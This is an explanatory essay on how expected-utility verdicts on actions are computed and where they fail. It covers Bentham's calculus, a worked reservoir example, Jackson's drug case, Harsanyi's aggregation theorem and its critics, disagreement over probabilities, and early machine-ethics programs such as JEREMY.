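# Expected-Utility Verdicts on Actions: How They Are Computed and Where They Fail

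## What is an expected-utility verdict, and how is it computed?

Consequentialism is the family of ethical theories in which the rightness of an act depends only on consequences. Its best-known form is the classic utilitarianism of Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick, who counted pleasure as the only thing good in itself and pain as the only thing bad in itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* defines act consequentialism as the view that an act is right if and only if it produces more good, after subtracting the bad, than anything else the agent could have done on that occasion.

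Agents seldom know in advance which act will have the best outcome. The standard way to choose under uncertainty is to score each action by its expected utility. For each action, an evaluator (the person, body or program doing the scoring) lists the possible outcomes, puts a number on how good each would be for everyone affected, multiplies each number by the outcome's probability, and adds up the results. An expected-utility verdict is the resulting ranking of actions, or the choice of the top one.

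This calculation requires only some of the claims of classic utilitarianism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on consequentialism breaks the classic theory into eleven claims, and one can accept many of them without the others. An evaluator who adds up utilities needs the claims that only the value of consequences matters and that the value of the whole depends on the values of its parts. Hedonism, the claim about pleasure and pain, is optional. So is the claim that a benefit to one person matters as much as a similar benefit to any other, since an evaluator can weight people differently. On a broad definition, even a theory that called acts right for increasing the number of goats in Texas would be consequentialist, and an evaluator could apply the same calculation to it.

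### The terms and the formula

An outcome is one complete way things may turn out after an action, at the level of detail the evaluator uses. It includes the action itself. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts both an act and everything it causes among the act's consequences. A prospect is a set of possible outcomes, each with its probability, so choosing an action means choosing a prospect. Utility is a number for how good an outcome is, either for one person or overall. A stakeholder is any person, group or other being whose good or harm enters the score, and a stakeholder weight is the number the evaluator multiplies that stakeholder's utility by before adding it to the rest.

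With these terms, the expected utility of an action *a* is

EU(a) = Σₒ [ P(o | a) × Σᵢ wᵢ × uᵢ(o) ]

The inner sum runs over stakeholders. For each outcome *o*, the evaluator multiplies each stakeholder *i*'s utility uᵢ(o) by the weight wᵢ and adds the results to get the outcome's total. The outer sum runs over outcomes. The evaluator multiplies each outcome's total by P(o | a), the probability that *o* happens if the agent does *a*, and adds the results to get the action's EU. For any one action, these probabilities add up to 1. The verdict is the action with the largest EU.

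P can stand for more than one kind of probability. *On Consequentialism and Fairness* (Card and Smith, 2020) uses the true probability "according to the universe", which no agent can look up. The alternatives are the agent's credences, or degrees of belief, and the probabilities that the agent's evidence supports. These can differ. In an example from the entry on consequentialism, a boy feeds rotten meat to his little sister without knowing that it makes people sick. The meal is harmless according to his credences, but anyone better informed would assign a high probability to illness, so the verdict on the meal depends on which probabilities are used.

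If every weight wᵢ is 1, a unit of good counts the same whoever receives it. Card and Smith observe that giving each being its own value function already lets some beings count for more than others, for instance when the list includes animals. Writing wᵢ separately makes explicit how much each being counts, apart from how well off it is. The zero and the unit of each person's utility scale uᵢ are usually arbitrary, which matters when we add different people's utilities.

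Yudkowsky and alexei give a small example in *Expected utility agent*. An action has a 50% chance of an outcome worth 20, a 25% chance of one worth 35 and a 25% chance of one worth 45. Its expected utility is the average of these values weighted by probability, which is 10 + 8.75 + 11.25 = 30. The word "expected" is slightly misleading, since none of the three outcomes is worth 30. Feldman (2006), in *Actual Utility, the Objection from Impracticality, and the Move to Expected Utility*, calls it a confusion to read the term as the amount of utility that the agent, or anyone else, expects.

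### A worked example: the reservoir

Suppose the manager of a reservoir must decide before a storm whether to release water or hold it. If the manager releases the water, the farmers who would have used it will certainly lose 20 units of utility, and the town below the dam will lose none. If the manager holds the water, there is a 0.9 probability that neither group loses anything and a 0.1 probability that water flows over the dam, in which case the farmers lose 40 units and the town loses 200. The calculation treats each group as a single stakeholder, with one number for all its members, and gives each a weight of 1.

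| Action | Outcome | Probability | Farmers | Town | Total | Probability × total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Farmers lose the water | 1 | −20 | 0 | −20 | −20 |
| Hold | Dam copes with the storm | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hold | Dam overtops | 0.1 | −40 | −200 | −240 | −24 |

Release scores −20. Hold scores 0 − 24 = −24. The verdict is to release, by a margin of 4.

All the scores are negative because the zero point is a storm that passes without loss. Adding 1,000 to every total would not change the ranking or the margin. The manager should also expect awkward questions afterwards, because nine times out of ten the dam would have withstood the storm and the farmers will have lost their water needlessly.

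### From Bentham's list to the modern formula

Bentham's *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789) contains a well-known early statement of this idea of adding up consequences. Bentham wrote that the value of a pleasure or pain to one person depends on its intensity, duration, certainty, and propinquity (how soon it comes). To judge the tendency of an act, he added fecundity, the chance that more sensations of the same kind will follow, and purity, the chance that sensations of the opposite kind will not. When several people are involved, he also counted extent, the number of people affected.

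Bentham's procedure then starts with one of the people whom the act seems to affect most immediately. The evaluator values each pleasure and pain that the act appears to produce for that person, both at first and later, and subtracts the total for the pains from the total for the pleasures. The evaluator repeats this for everyone else concerned and adds up the results. Bentham thought people already do this when they see their interests clearly. For example, buyers value an estate in land by how long they will have it, how certain they are to get it, and how soon.

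Most of the list has a place in the modern formula. Intensity and duration go into uᵢ(o), certainty becomes P(o | a), and extent becomes the sum over stakeholders. Fecundity and purity need no separate terms if the evaluator includes later pleasures and pains in the description of each outcome. Bentham's chapter has no rule for combining the dimensions. He says that certainty makes a pleasure worth more, but not how much more. *The Hedonistic Calculus*, a set of course notes from Lander University, supplies a rule by multiplying intensity by duration to get the size of a pleasure, multiplying that by its probability, and repeating the calculation for each person.

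Propinquity is harder to fit into the formula above, which has no separate term for time, so an evaluator who wants to discount the future must build the discount into the utilities. The Lander notes suggest that students find sums of money at different dates that they value equally, and give one student's answers, which run from $1 in a week through $10 in a month to $12,000 in twenty years. Card and Smith instead use a discount factor between 0, where only immediate consequences count, and 1, where all times count equally.

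Bentham calculated person by person, whereas the reservoir table goes outcome by outcome. With the weights fixed, both orders give the same total, but Bentham's shows how much each group loses. Holding gives the farmers an expected loss of 0.1 × 40 = 4 and the town one of 0.1 × 200 = 20, for the same total of 24. Releasing gives the farmers a loss of 20 and the town none. The verdict to release therefore raises the farmers' expected loss by 16 in order to lower the town's by 20.

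Utility has changed meaning since 1789, when Bentham used it to measure pleasure and pain. In modern decision theory, a utility is whatever number plays the right role in the expected-utility formula, and theorists derive its existence from axioms about consistent choice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, the number can stand for the strength of the reasons to choose an outcome rather than the outcome's goodness, and these may include reasons a strict consequentialist would not recognise.

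### The best action and the best bet

"The best action" can mean the action that will in fact turn out best, or the one with the best expectation. Frank Jackson, a philosopher, published the standard case for telling them apart in 1991. Jill, a physician, is treating John for a skin complaint that is minor but not trivial. Drug A will relieve the complaint without curing it. One of drugs B and C will cure John completely and the other will kill him, and Jill has no way to tell which is which. (In Jackson's wording A is only "very likely" to bring relief; treating the relief as certain keeps the sums short.)

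Suppose partial relief is worth 8, a cure 10 and death −100. A has an expected utility of 8, and B and C each have an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−100) = −45, so Jill should give A.

Yet A is certain not to be the best drug. Whichever of B and C is the cure would do John more good, and a fully informed Jill would prescribe it. The example shows that uncertain agents should not simply do whatever is most likely to be best, because that rule ignores how much is lost when the chosen act turns out not to be best. B has a 50% chance of being the best drug and A has none, so under this rule Jill would risk John's life for a slightly better complexion. The reservoir manager would likewise hold the water, since holding has a 90% chance of turning out better.

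The exact utilities hardly matter to Jackson's point. The entry on uncertainty uses 90, 100 and −100, Feldman has a version with 75 for the safe drug, and the verdict is the same in both. With relief at 8 and a cure at 10, the gamble has lower expected utility than the safe drug whenever the bad drug's result is worth less than 6, and −100 is far below that. A small change in the utilities could reverse the reservoir verdict.

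### Why most consequentialists use expectations, and what the other side replies

Philosophers have long disagreed about whether an action's rightness depends only on its actual consequences. Broad (1914) contrasted Bertrand Russell's theory, which also considered probable consequences, with G. E. Moore's, which considered only actual ones. Broad found Moore's view simpler and, at first sight, much more paradoxical. Moore's view still has defenders. Hájek (2024), in *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*, gives the standard statement of "objective" consequentialism in Moore's terms: a right action is one that has the best consequences.

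One reason to judge acts by their expected results is that an agent can use expectations to decide what to do. Jackson, quoted in Heydari Fard's *Decision-Theoretic Consequentialism and the Desire-Luck Problem* (2018), argued that the fact that an act would have the best results is no guide in itself, because a guide to action must somehow be "present to the agent's mind". Telling Jill to prescribe the cure is useless advice if she doesn't know which drug it is. On Jackson's account, the probabilities come from the agent's beliefs, but the ranking of outcomes comes from the consequentialist theory of value, so an agent cannot make an act right simply by caring about the wrong things.

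The other reason is that judging by actual results gives verdicts most people find hard to accept. Suppose Alice buys a runaway teenager a bus ticket home, and the teenager dies when the bus has a freak accident. If only actual consequences count, buying the ticket was wrong. In the International Encyclopedia of Ethics (2020), David Cummiskey gives the example of a rescuer who saves a drowning infant who grows up to be the next Hitler. Cummiskey treats the best actual outcome as the goal and the best expected outcome as the means to it, and reports that most consequentialists judge rightness from the agent's perspective.

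Defenders of actual consequences can reply that Alice acted wrongly but that nobody should blame her. In *Subjective versus Objective Moral Wrongness*, Graham credits the best-known use of this reply to Moore and describes a bystander, Chen, who can flip a light switch to help someone look for a wallet. Chen doesn't know that flipping the switch will set off a bomb and kill twenty people. Graham's objectivist says that flipping it is wrong but blameless. Refusing to flip it would be right, but Chen would deserve blame for refusing, since as far as she can tell, helping has no downside. This won't persuade people who find it absurd, but the position is consistent and greatly weakens the appeal to intuition.

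Graham's answer to the charge of uselessness is better. Someone who cares only about their own well-being can take a theory of well-being, use its valuations of the possible outcomes in a reasonable decision theory, and act on the result. The theory of well-being is useful to them even though it mentions nobody's beliefs or evidence. A moral theory about actual consequences can be useful in the same way. Critics may object that the agent is using two theories, but Graham replies that every moral theory has to be combined with something else, if only deductive logic. This seems right, and it also narrows the dispute, because a follower of Moore who chooses this way, with expected utility as the decision theory, will give John drug A and release the water, as Jackson would.

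In *What's at Stake in the Objective/Subjective Wrongness Debate?* (2021), Chappell doubts that much remains to argue about. Chappell holds that a conscientious person ultimately cares about something objective that comes in degrees, and should decide what to do by finding the act with the best prospect of achieving more of it. Chappell asks whether anyone would really deny either point. The degrees are essential because, if acts were simply right or wrong, an agent might well choose the act most likely to be right, and Jill would be back to choosing between B and C.

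Feldman instead replies that if the trouble with actual utility is that agents cannot work it out, expected utility is worse. Feldman lays out the procedure in nine steps and has Jill try to follow it. She must list her alternatives, but at least 24,000 prescription drugs are available in the United States, and with doses and combinations she has well over a million options. For each option she must list the possible outcomes, which for Feldman are total ways the world might be, so there are at least thousands and perhaps infinitely many. She then needs a value and a probability for every outcome. Feldman remarks that her patient would be dead and buried before she finished. Feldman thinks rough estimates do not help, because a defender of actual utility can use them too.

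That last step does not work in Jackson's case. Someone guessing which act will actually be best would choose B or C, both of which have very low expected utility, while someone roughly estimating expected utility would choose A. The rest of the argument still applies to anyone who claims to have computed expected utility over complete futures, but it is much weaker against a short calculation with a few options and known frequencies. Feldman grants that a doctor who has time and can look up success rates and side effects might sensibly do one. The reservoir manager's calculation is of this limited kind, so its verdict holds only relative to the outcomes the manager chose to list.

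Feldman also shows that a verdict on an act should not be used as a verdict on the person who performs it. Suppose a doctor who has been drinking gets the calculation wrong, gives up, and hands over the first bottle in the drawer, which happens to contain the drug with the highest expected utility. A careful colleague double-checks every calculation but prescribes the wrong drug because solar radiation has made the calculator malfunction. The drunk doctor deserves blame despite having maximised expected utility, while the colleague deserves none despite having failed to do so.

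### What the evaluator has to supply

The numbers in the reservoir table all came from outside the formula. Before doing any arithmetic, the manager had to choose which actions and outcomes to list, and left out releasing half the water and the dam failing outright. The probability of 0.1 came from a rain forecast and a model of the dam. If it had been 0.08, holding would have scored −19.2 and had the highest score. Somebody judged that the town would lose five times what the farmers would if the dam overtopped, which assumes that the two groups' losses can be measured on a common scale. Somebody also set both weights at 1 and counted only farmers and townspeople as stakeholders, so the fish, the insurers and next year's farmers count for nothing. Card and Smith name three matters on which reasonable people might disagree: the value of outcomes, the likely effects of actions, and the weight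 of the distant future. In the reservoir example, they might also disagree about what belongs on the lists and how to combine the numbers, since an evaluator who multiplies by probabilities and adds across people has already taken a view about risk and about how one person's loss bears on another's gain.

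## Why multiply by probabilities and add across people?

Bentham, Mill and Sidgwick all added up the good of different people, but none of them gave much of a reason for it. An evaluator could instead rank outcomes by how the worst-off person fares, or count gains to the badly off more heavily. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi published a theorem that provides an argument for adding. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, rank it among the twentieth century's most important contributions to ethics, and think ethicists have neglected it because of the mathematics. The argument starts from rules for ranking gambles, which explain the multiplication by probabilities. Harsanyi needed only one further premise to get the addition across people.

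### Utility numbers from gambles

In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed that anyone whose ranking of prospects obeys a few axioms ranks them as if by expected utility. The ranking can concern what a person prefers, what is better for that person, or what is better overall. A standard version has four axioms:

- Completeness: of any two prospects, at least one is at least as good as the other.
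- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: if A is better than B, then a gamble that yields A with some probability and C otherwise is better than a gamble that yields B with the same probability and C otherwise.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, then some gamble between A and C is better than B, and some other gamble between A and C is worse than B.

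The evaluator must also treat a gamble whose prizes are gambles as equivalent to the single gamble you get by multiplying the probabilities. Independence is the controversial axiom, because people who are wary of risk often violate it.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk use fruit to show where utility numbers come from. Suppose someone likes bananas most, strawberries less and coconuts least. We assign a banana the number 1 and a coconut the number 0, then offer this person a choice between a strawberry for certain and a gamble with probability *s* of a banana and otherwise a coconut. The utility of a strawberry is the value of *s* at which they are indifferent. If that value is 0.5, strawberries lie halfway between the other two, and if it is 0.1, the person barely prefers strawberries to coconuts.

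Now suppose a person has an even chance of getting a strawberry or an apple, where the apple has utility *a*. We can replace each fruit with the banana-and-coconut gamble that is exactly as good. The person then has a 0.5*s* + 0.5*a* chance of getting a banana and otherwise gets a coconut, so the original gamble has utility 0.5*s* + 0.5*a*, which is its expected utility. Multiplying by probabilities works because the utilities are themselves probabilities of getting a banana.

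The choice of bananas and coconuts as endpoints was arbitrary, so the scale's zero and unit have no meaning. Choosing other endpoints would multiply every utility by the same positive constant and then add another constant, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. Ratios of differences would stay the same, so it is meaningful to say that the step from coconut to strawberry is twice the step from strawberry to banana. Fruit outside the original range also fits on the scale. If a banana is exactly as good as a 0.8 chance of grapes and a 0.2 chance of a coconut, grapes have utility 1/0.8 = 1.25.

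In the reservoir example, the farmers lose 20 if the manager releases the water and 40 if the dam overtops. If these are von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities, the farmers must be indifferent between losing the water for certain and running a 50% risk of overtopping. Suppose they would run a risk of up to 70% to keep their water. Then their loss from a release is 0.7 × 40 = 28, so release scores −28 and holding is better at −24. The manager can check the farmers' numbers by asking them about gambles like this, but can't check the town's loss of 200 the same way. The town faces only two outcomes, flood and no flood, and it would make the same choices between gambles on them whether the gap between them was 200 or 2.

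### Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

Harsanyi assumed that the ranking of prospects by how good they are for each person satisfies the axioms, and that the ranking by overall goodness does too. (He wrote about preferences, but many philosophers now state the theorem in terms of what is better for people.) He linked the rankings with the ex ante Pareto principle, which compares people's prospects before the uncertainty resolves: if one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall. These premises imply that the overall good of a prospect is a weighted sum of its expected utilities for the individuals, with positive weights.

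Gustafsson and Kowalczyk derive this for two people. Ann likes apples and Bob likes strawberries, though both like bananas most and coconuts least. On each person's scale, a coconut is worth 0 and a banana 1. An apple is worth *a* to Ann and a strawberry *s* to Bob. On the scale of overall good, two coconuts are worth 0 and two bananas 1. The task is to find *x*, the overall utility of giving Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry.

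Consider two gambles on a fair coin.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Together | Ann gets an apple, Bob a strawberry | Both get coconuts |
| Separate | Ann gets an apple, Bob a coconut | Ann gets a coconut, Bob a strawberry |

In either gamble, Ann has an even chance of an apple or a coconut, and Bob has an even chance of a strawberry or a coconut. The two gambles are equally good for Ann and equally good for Bob, so by the Pareto principle they are equally good overall. The "together" gamble has an overall utility of 0.5*x*, because two coconuts are worth 0.

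We can value the "separate" gamble by valuing its outcomes. In one, Ann gets an apple and Bob gets a coconut. For Ann, an apple is exactly as good as a gamble that gives her a banana with probability *a* and a coconut otherwise. Bob gets a coconut either way, so by the Pareto principle the outcome is as good overall as a gamble that gives Ann a banana and Bob a coconut with probability *a*, and gives both of them coconuts otherwise. Let *w* be the overall utility of a banana for Ann and a coconut for Bob. Then an apple for Ann and a coconut for Bob has utility *aw*. By the same reasoning, a coconut for Ann and a strawberry for Bob has utility *sv*, where *v* is the overall utility of a coconut for Ann and a banana for Bob.

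The "separate" gamble is thus worth 0.5*aw* + 0.5*sv*. Since the two gambles are equally good, 0.5*x* = 0.5*aw* + 0.5*sv*, and so

x = aw + sv

Overall good is Ann's utility times one constant plus Bob's utility times another. If *a* is 0.6, *s* is 0.5, *w* is 0.7 and *v* is 0.3, the apple and the strawberry together are worth (0.6 × 0.7) + (0.5 × 0.3) = 0.57.

We add across people because of the step with the coin. In one gamble Ann and Bob do well or badly together, and in the other each does well exactly when the other does badly. The Pareto principle makes that difference irrelevant, so Bob's fruit cannot affect how much Ann's fruit contributes to the total. Anyone who cares whether people's fortunes rise and fall together should object to this step, as several of Harsanyi's critics do.

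The derivation also assumes that any fruit for Ann can go with any fruit for Bob. Harsanyi relied on such an assumption for decades before he stated it. Some combinations can't occur in reality (a flood that ruins the town also harms the farmers), but Gustafsson and Kowalczyk think the assumption is harmless, because an ethical theory can consider merely possible cases. The theorem also holds without it, but the proof uses less intuitive algebra and no longer guarantees that the weights are unique. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) shows that small violations of the Pareto principle still lead to a rule close to a weighted sum.

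### The weights

The theorem establishes that weights exist, but nothing in the derivation gives *w* and *v* a value. Applying the same steps to two bananas shows that the weights must add up to 1, but 0.7 and 0.3 satisfy the premises as well as 0.5 and 0.5 do. In the reservoir example, if the farmers' weight stays at 1 and the town's drops from 1 to 0.8, the flood counts as a loss of 40 + 160 = 200, holding scores −20, and the two actions tie. With any lower weight for the town, the manager should hold. Two managers who accept every axiom and the Pareto principle can therefore still disagree about whether to open the gates if they give the town different weights.

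Harsanyi knew this. In 1955 he accepted that different observers would arrive at different weightings, as Mongin and Pivato recount in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*. He later proposed choosing each person's utility scale so that all the weights are equal. Mongin and Pivato regret the change, and rightly, because each scale has an arbitrary unit. Anyone can make the weights equal by rescaling, and the premises don't favour one rescaling over another.

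Giving everyone equal weight requires a further premise. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk suggest that two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of well-being. The same utility scale then applies to everyone, without separate weights for different people. But this premise is meaningful only if one person's level of well-being can be compared with another's.

In 1953, Harsanyi had sketched another argument for adding, the impartial-observer argument. In it, an observer must choose between policies without knowing who in society they will turn out to be, with an equal chance of being anyone. If the observer obeys the axioms and adopts each person's preferences when imagining being that person, the observer ranks policies by average utility. John Rawls, who made a similar device famous as the veil of ignorance, denied that people behind it should use probabilities, and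 thought they would choose the policy under which the worst-off person does best. Other critics doubt that anyone who had given up all their own preferences would still be a particular person who could judge.

Mongin and Pivato point out that the weights of 1/*n* in the observer's average solve the problem of weights only if something else fixes the utility scales. Multiplying Ann's scale by ten and dividing her weight by ten leaves the ranking unchanged.

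### Diamond's coin toss

Suppose an evaluator has one indivisible good, worth 1 to either Ann or Bob, and can give it to Ann or toss a coin for it. If the evaluator weights Ann and Bob equally and adds their utilities, the total is 1 whoever gets the good, so the evaluator is indifferent between the two procedures. Diamond (1967), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, objected that the toss is better because it gives Bob a "fair shake".

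Diamond's judgement is compatible with the Pareto principle, since the toss is better for Bob and worse for Ann. But it conflicts with the axioms for overall good, which imply that if giving the good to Ann and giving it to Bob are equally good, a toss between them is no better than either. Harsanyi answered that someone judging for society should meet the same standards of rationality as anyone else. Amartya Sen, the economist and philosopher, replied that this takes for granted what those standards are. Mark Machina, another economist, described a mother with one present and two children who would rather toss a coin than pick a child herself, which doesn't seem irrational.

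Harsanyi also argued that Ann and Bob have already had their fair chance, in the "great lottery of life" that made one of them Ann and the other Bob. Bob may object that a lottery held before his birth does little to compensate him. Mongin and Pivato cite a more formal reply, that lotteries over who a person is and lotteries over what a person gets need not obey the same axioms.

A better defence of Harsanyi is that rejecting independence is not enough to justify Diamond's preference for the coin toss. Under a milder rule, two prospects are equally good if they turn out equally well however the uncertainty resolves. The toss gives the good to Ann on heads and to Bob on tails. An impartial evaluator ranks both outcomes equal to giving it to Ann outright, so by the milder rule the toss is no better than doing that. Someone who prefers the toss must either reject this rule as well or deny that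 the outcomes are equally good.

It is natural to deny this, because losing a fair toss differs from being passed over. If being passed over is a harm, Bob's utility should be lower when Ann gets the good outright, and the sum then favours the toss without violating any axiom. But the evaluator must then describe outcomes partly by how they came about, and no action can have "Bob loses a fair toss" as its certain result. This makes it harder to defend the free recombination of outcomes that made the fruit derivation so easy.

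Egalitarians can attack the Pareto principle too. In an example from Mongin and Pivato, a coin toss decides which of two people gets a utility of 9 and which gets 81, so each expects 45. In a second gamble, the toss decides who gets 25 and who gets 64, so each expects 44.5. The Pareto principle ranks the first gamble higher because it is better for both people, but the second leaves a smaller gap between them however the coin lands. An evaluator who adds the square roots of people's utilities scores the first gamble's outcome 3 + 9 = 12 and the second's 5 + 8 = 13, and so chooses the gamble that gives both people a lower expected utility. That seems like a lot to give up for equality, especially if the two people have been told the odds.

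### Do the summed numbers measure well-being?

Sen's main objection is to the interpretation of Harsanyi's theorem, not its premises. A von Neumann-Morgenstern utility is a number for predicting or guiding choices between gambles, and the theorem does not show that it measures how well off anyone is. *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem* (Fleurbaey and Mongin, 2015) quotes Sen's complaint that Harsanyi's result "does not yield utilitarianism as such". The economist John Weymark later developed the objection.

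Suppose well-being can be measured on its own scale, and each person's von Neumann-Morgenstern utility is the square root of their well-being. Compare an outcome in which Ann and Bob each have 5 units of well-being with one in which Ann has 10 and Bob has none. Total well-being is the same in both, so a utilitarian would be indifferent. But the utilities add up to about 4.47 in the equal outcome and 3.16 in the unequal one. Harsanyi's weighted sum, with equal weights, therefore ranks the equal outcome higher, which makes it a version of the view that gives priority to the worse off.

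The square root also describes an attitude to risk. A person with this utility function is better off with 5 units for certain than with an even chance of 10 or nothing. Under Harsanyi's premises, caution about gambling with one person's well-being and a preference for equality between people go together. This connection is useful even if Sen is right about utilitarianism.

One can get from the theorem to utilitarianism by adding Bernoulli's hypothesis, that one prospect is better for someone than another exactly when it gives them more expected well-being. The philosopher John Broome concedes that the hypothesis looks implausible at first, because it implies that an even chance of doubling one's well-being or losing all of it is as good as keeping what one has. He suggests that well-being may have no definite quantities until someone defines them, and that the hypothesis can serve as the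 definition.

Greaves develops this line in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, calling the dispute "a semantic storm in a teacup". Greaves compares well-being to the size of cubic boxes. People moving the boxes through a doorway can tell which is bigger, but "twice as big" has no definite meaning, because it could mean twice the width, twice the area of a face or twice the volume. Greaves argues that talk of well-being before the 1940s probably ranked lives as better and worse without settling how much better. On that view, Harsanyi picked one way of making the term precise, and utilitarianism in that sense follows, except for the problem of weights.

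That verdict depends on whether well-being lacks a scale of its own. Someone who believes, as Bentham did, that pleasure comes in amounts will object that Harsanyi is adding up something other than well-being. Fleurbaey and Mongin therefore grant Sen's assumption that well-being has its own scale. They consider a classical utilitarian who adds up well-being when outcomes are certain and wants to extend this ranking to gambles while respecting the axioms and the Pareto principle. Given some technical conditions, they prove that this is possible only if each person's well-being and von Neumann-Morgenstern utility are the same except for their zero point and unit.

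In the square-root example, Ann and Bob are each better off with 5 units for certain than with a coin toss that gives one of them 10 and the other nothing. By the Pareto principle, equal shares are better than the toss. But a utilitarian who adds well-being counts equal shares as just as good as giving all 10 units to Ann or all 10 to Bob, since the total is the same. By the axioms, a toss between two equally good outcomes is as good as either, so the toss is as good as equal shares. The utilitarian has to give up the axioms, the Pareto principle or adding well-being.

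So a utilitarian who accepts Harsanyi's premises cannot also hold that Harsanyi's utilities are irrelevant to well-being. The proof gives no reason to be a utilitarian, and Fleurbaey and Mongin don't claim that it does. The weights in their result may still be unequal. When the manager's figures for the farmers and the town are sums of money or years of life, the theorem supports adding them only if they also match the risks that would be worth running for the people concerned.

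### Whose probabilities?

Everyone in the fruit example agrees on the coin's probabilities, but people seldom agree that closely about storms. Suppose the farmers put the probability of overtopping at 0.05 and the town puts it at 0.2. With the farmers' figure, holding scores 0.05 × −240 = −12, which is better than releasing. With the town's figure, it scores 0.2 × −240 = −48, which is much worse than releasing.

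The manager might try to respect both groups by weighting each group's loss by that group's own probability of a flood. The expected loss from holding is then 0.05 × 40 + 0.2 × 200 = 42, as if the probability of a flood were 0.175, and the manager releases the water. If the farmers would instead lose 200 and the town 40, the total loss is the same, but the expected loss from holding is 0.05 × 200 + 0.2 × 40 = 18, as if the probability were 0.075, and the manager holds. The implied probability has changed because the losses are divided differently between the two groups.

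Philippe Mongin proved in 1995 that the difficulty is general. Mongin and Pivato state his result for two people, each with their own utilities and probabilities, and an observer who also maximises expected utility. Suppose the observer respects the Pareto principle and the two people agree about at least one pair of prospects. Then if their utilities differ by more than the choice of zero point and unit, their probabilities must be identical. Roughly, with two possible states of the world, the observer's score has one term for each state, while a weighted sum of the individuals' scores has four, one for each person in each state. The four terms reduce to two for every possible prospect only if the people share their probabilities or their utilities, or if the observer ignores one of them.

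In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (written in 1997 and published in 2015), Mongin blames the Pareto principle. He describes a poor country whose people all want a bridge to a richer neighbour. Some want it because they expect it to end a traditional way of life they think backward, while others want it because they expect it to add a little convenience and leave that way of life intact. Mongin calls this agreement for incompatible reasons spurious unanimity, and he denies that it gives anyone else a reason to build the bridge. An obituary, *Philippe Mongin*, mentions another case, in which two sides agree to go to war because both are confident.

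Ann thinks an event has probability 0.6, and Bob thinks it has probability 0.4. A bet gives Ann 20 and takes 25 from Bob if the event happens, and gives Bob 20 and takes 25 from Ann if it doesn't. Each expects to gain 0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 25 = 2, so both want the bet. But if an evaluator weights them equally, the bet loses 5 in total whatever happens.

Letting people have sets of probabilities instead of exact ones does not generally remove the conflict. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) shows that, even with a much more flexible social ranking, the planner generally has to ignore somebody unless there is a probability distribution that everyone finds most plausible. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) adds the natural-sounding condition that society should rank one option at least as high as another only if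 some individual does. With this condition added, respecting everyone requires them all to have the same single probability distribution.

Another remedy is to apply the Pareto principle only where people agree on the relevant probabilities. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler proved in 2004 that the observer should then add utilities and average everyone's probabilities. But averaging can lose information that people have. In Mongin and Pivato's example, Ann and Bob initially assign three possible states probabilities of 0.49, 0.02 and 0.49. Ann then learns that the third state is false, and Bob learns that the first is. Each now assigns the middle state a probability of about 0.04, and so does their average, although the two facts together imply that the middle state is the true one. Suppose one option yields 100 for each of them in the outer states and nothing in the middle one, while another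 yields 100 for each only in the middle one. Ann and Bob agree that the first option has about a 0.96 chance of success, so even the restricted Pareto principle requires the observer to choose it, and it yields nothing. Their unanimity is still spurious, because Ann is counting on the first state and Bob on the third. Mongin has a similar case with balls drawn from an urn, in which the error disappears once the two people hear each other's answers and revise their own.

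The remaining approach takes utilities from the people affected and probabilities from the evaluator. Its defenders apply the Pareto principle only ex post, to outcomes after the uncertainty has resolved, so the evaluator doesn't have to follow a mistake about the odds that everyone shares. Mongin complains that they don't say where the evaluator's probabilities should come from. He also finds merit in the objection that no outcome is ever final. When the farmers rate an overtopped dam at −40, they are already guessing about crop prices and next year's rain, so their own probabilities enter the calculation through their utilities.

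That problem has no fully satisfactory solution, but the manager can reduce it by describing outcomes in more detail and asking the farmers what their −40 assumes. The manager also needs a single probability for the flood itself. Averaging 0.05 and 0.2 gives 0.125 and a verdict to release, but the manager would do better to find out why the two figures differ. The farmers may remember worse storms that the dam survived, and the town may have noticed a leak.

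## What have programs that do this calculation achieved?

Since at least 2005, researchers in a field called machine ethics have built this calculation, or parts of it, into software and robots. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 48 systems from this field. It found that nearly all the consequentialist ones judged each act by its own consequences, as the reservoir manager does, instead of choosing general rules by their consequences.

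### JEREMY, a calculator for Bentham's sum

In 2005 two computer scientists, Michael Anderson and Chris Armen, and a philosopher, Susan Leigh Anderson, set out to program Bentham's theory. For each action, the algorithm computes

total net pleasure = Σ (intensity × duration × probability)

where the sum runs over the people affected and intensity goes from −2 to 2. Their program, JEREMY, left out duration to make the input simpler. As Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006), in *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, describe it, the user types in each action and each person it affects, then picks one of five levels of pleasure or displeasure and one of three likelihoods. The program converts the likelihoods to 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, multiplies, adds, and displays the action with the highest total.

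Suppose the reservoir manager uses JEREMY and enters the farmers as one person and the town as another. Losing the water is "somewhat displeasurable" for the farmers and "very likely", so releasing the water scores −1 × 0.8 = −0.8. If the manager holds the water, a flood is "not very likely" but would be "very displeasurable" for both, so holding it scores (−2 × 0.2) + (−2 × 0.2) = −0.8. The actions tie, so both are right according to the theory.

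The manager's own figures favoured release. JEREMY's scale stops at −2, so it counts the town's loss of 200 the same as the farmers' loss of 40, and the lowest likelihood it accepts is 0.2, twice the manager's 0.1. Duration would break the tie if, for example, the farmers suffer for 90 days in either case and the town suffers for 360 days after a flood. Releasing then scores −72 and holding scores −180. Entering two townspeople for every farmer would also make release score higher.

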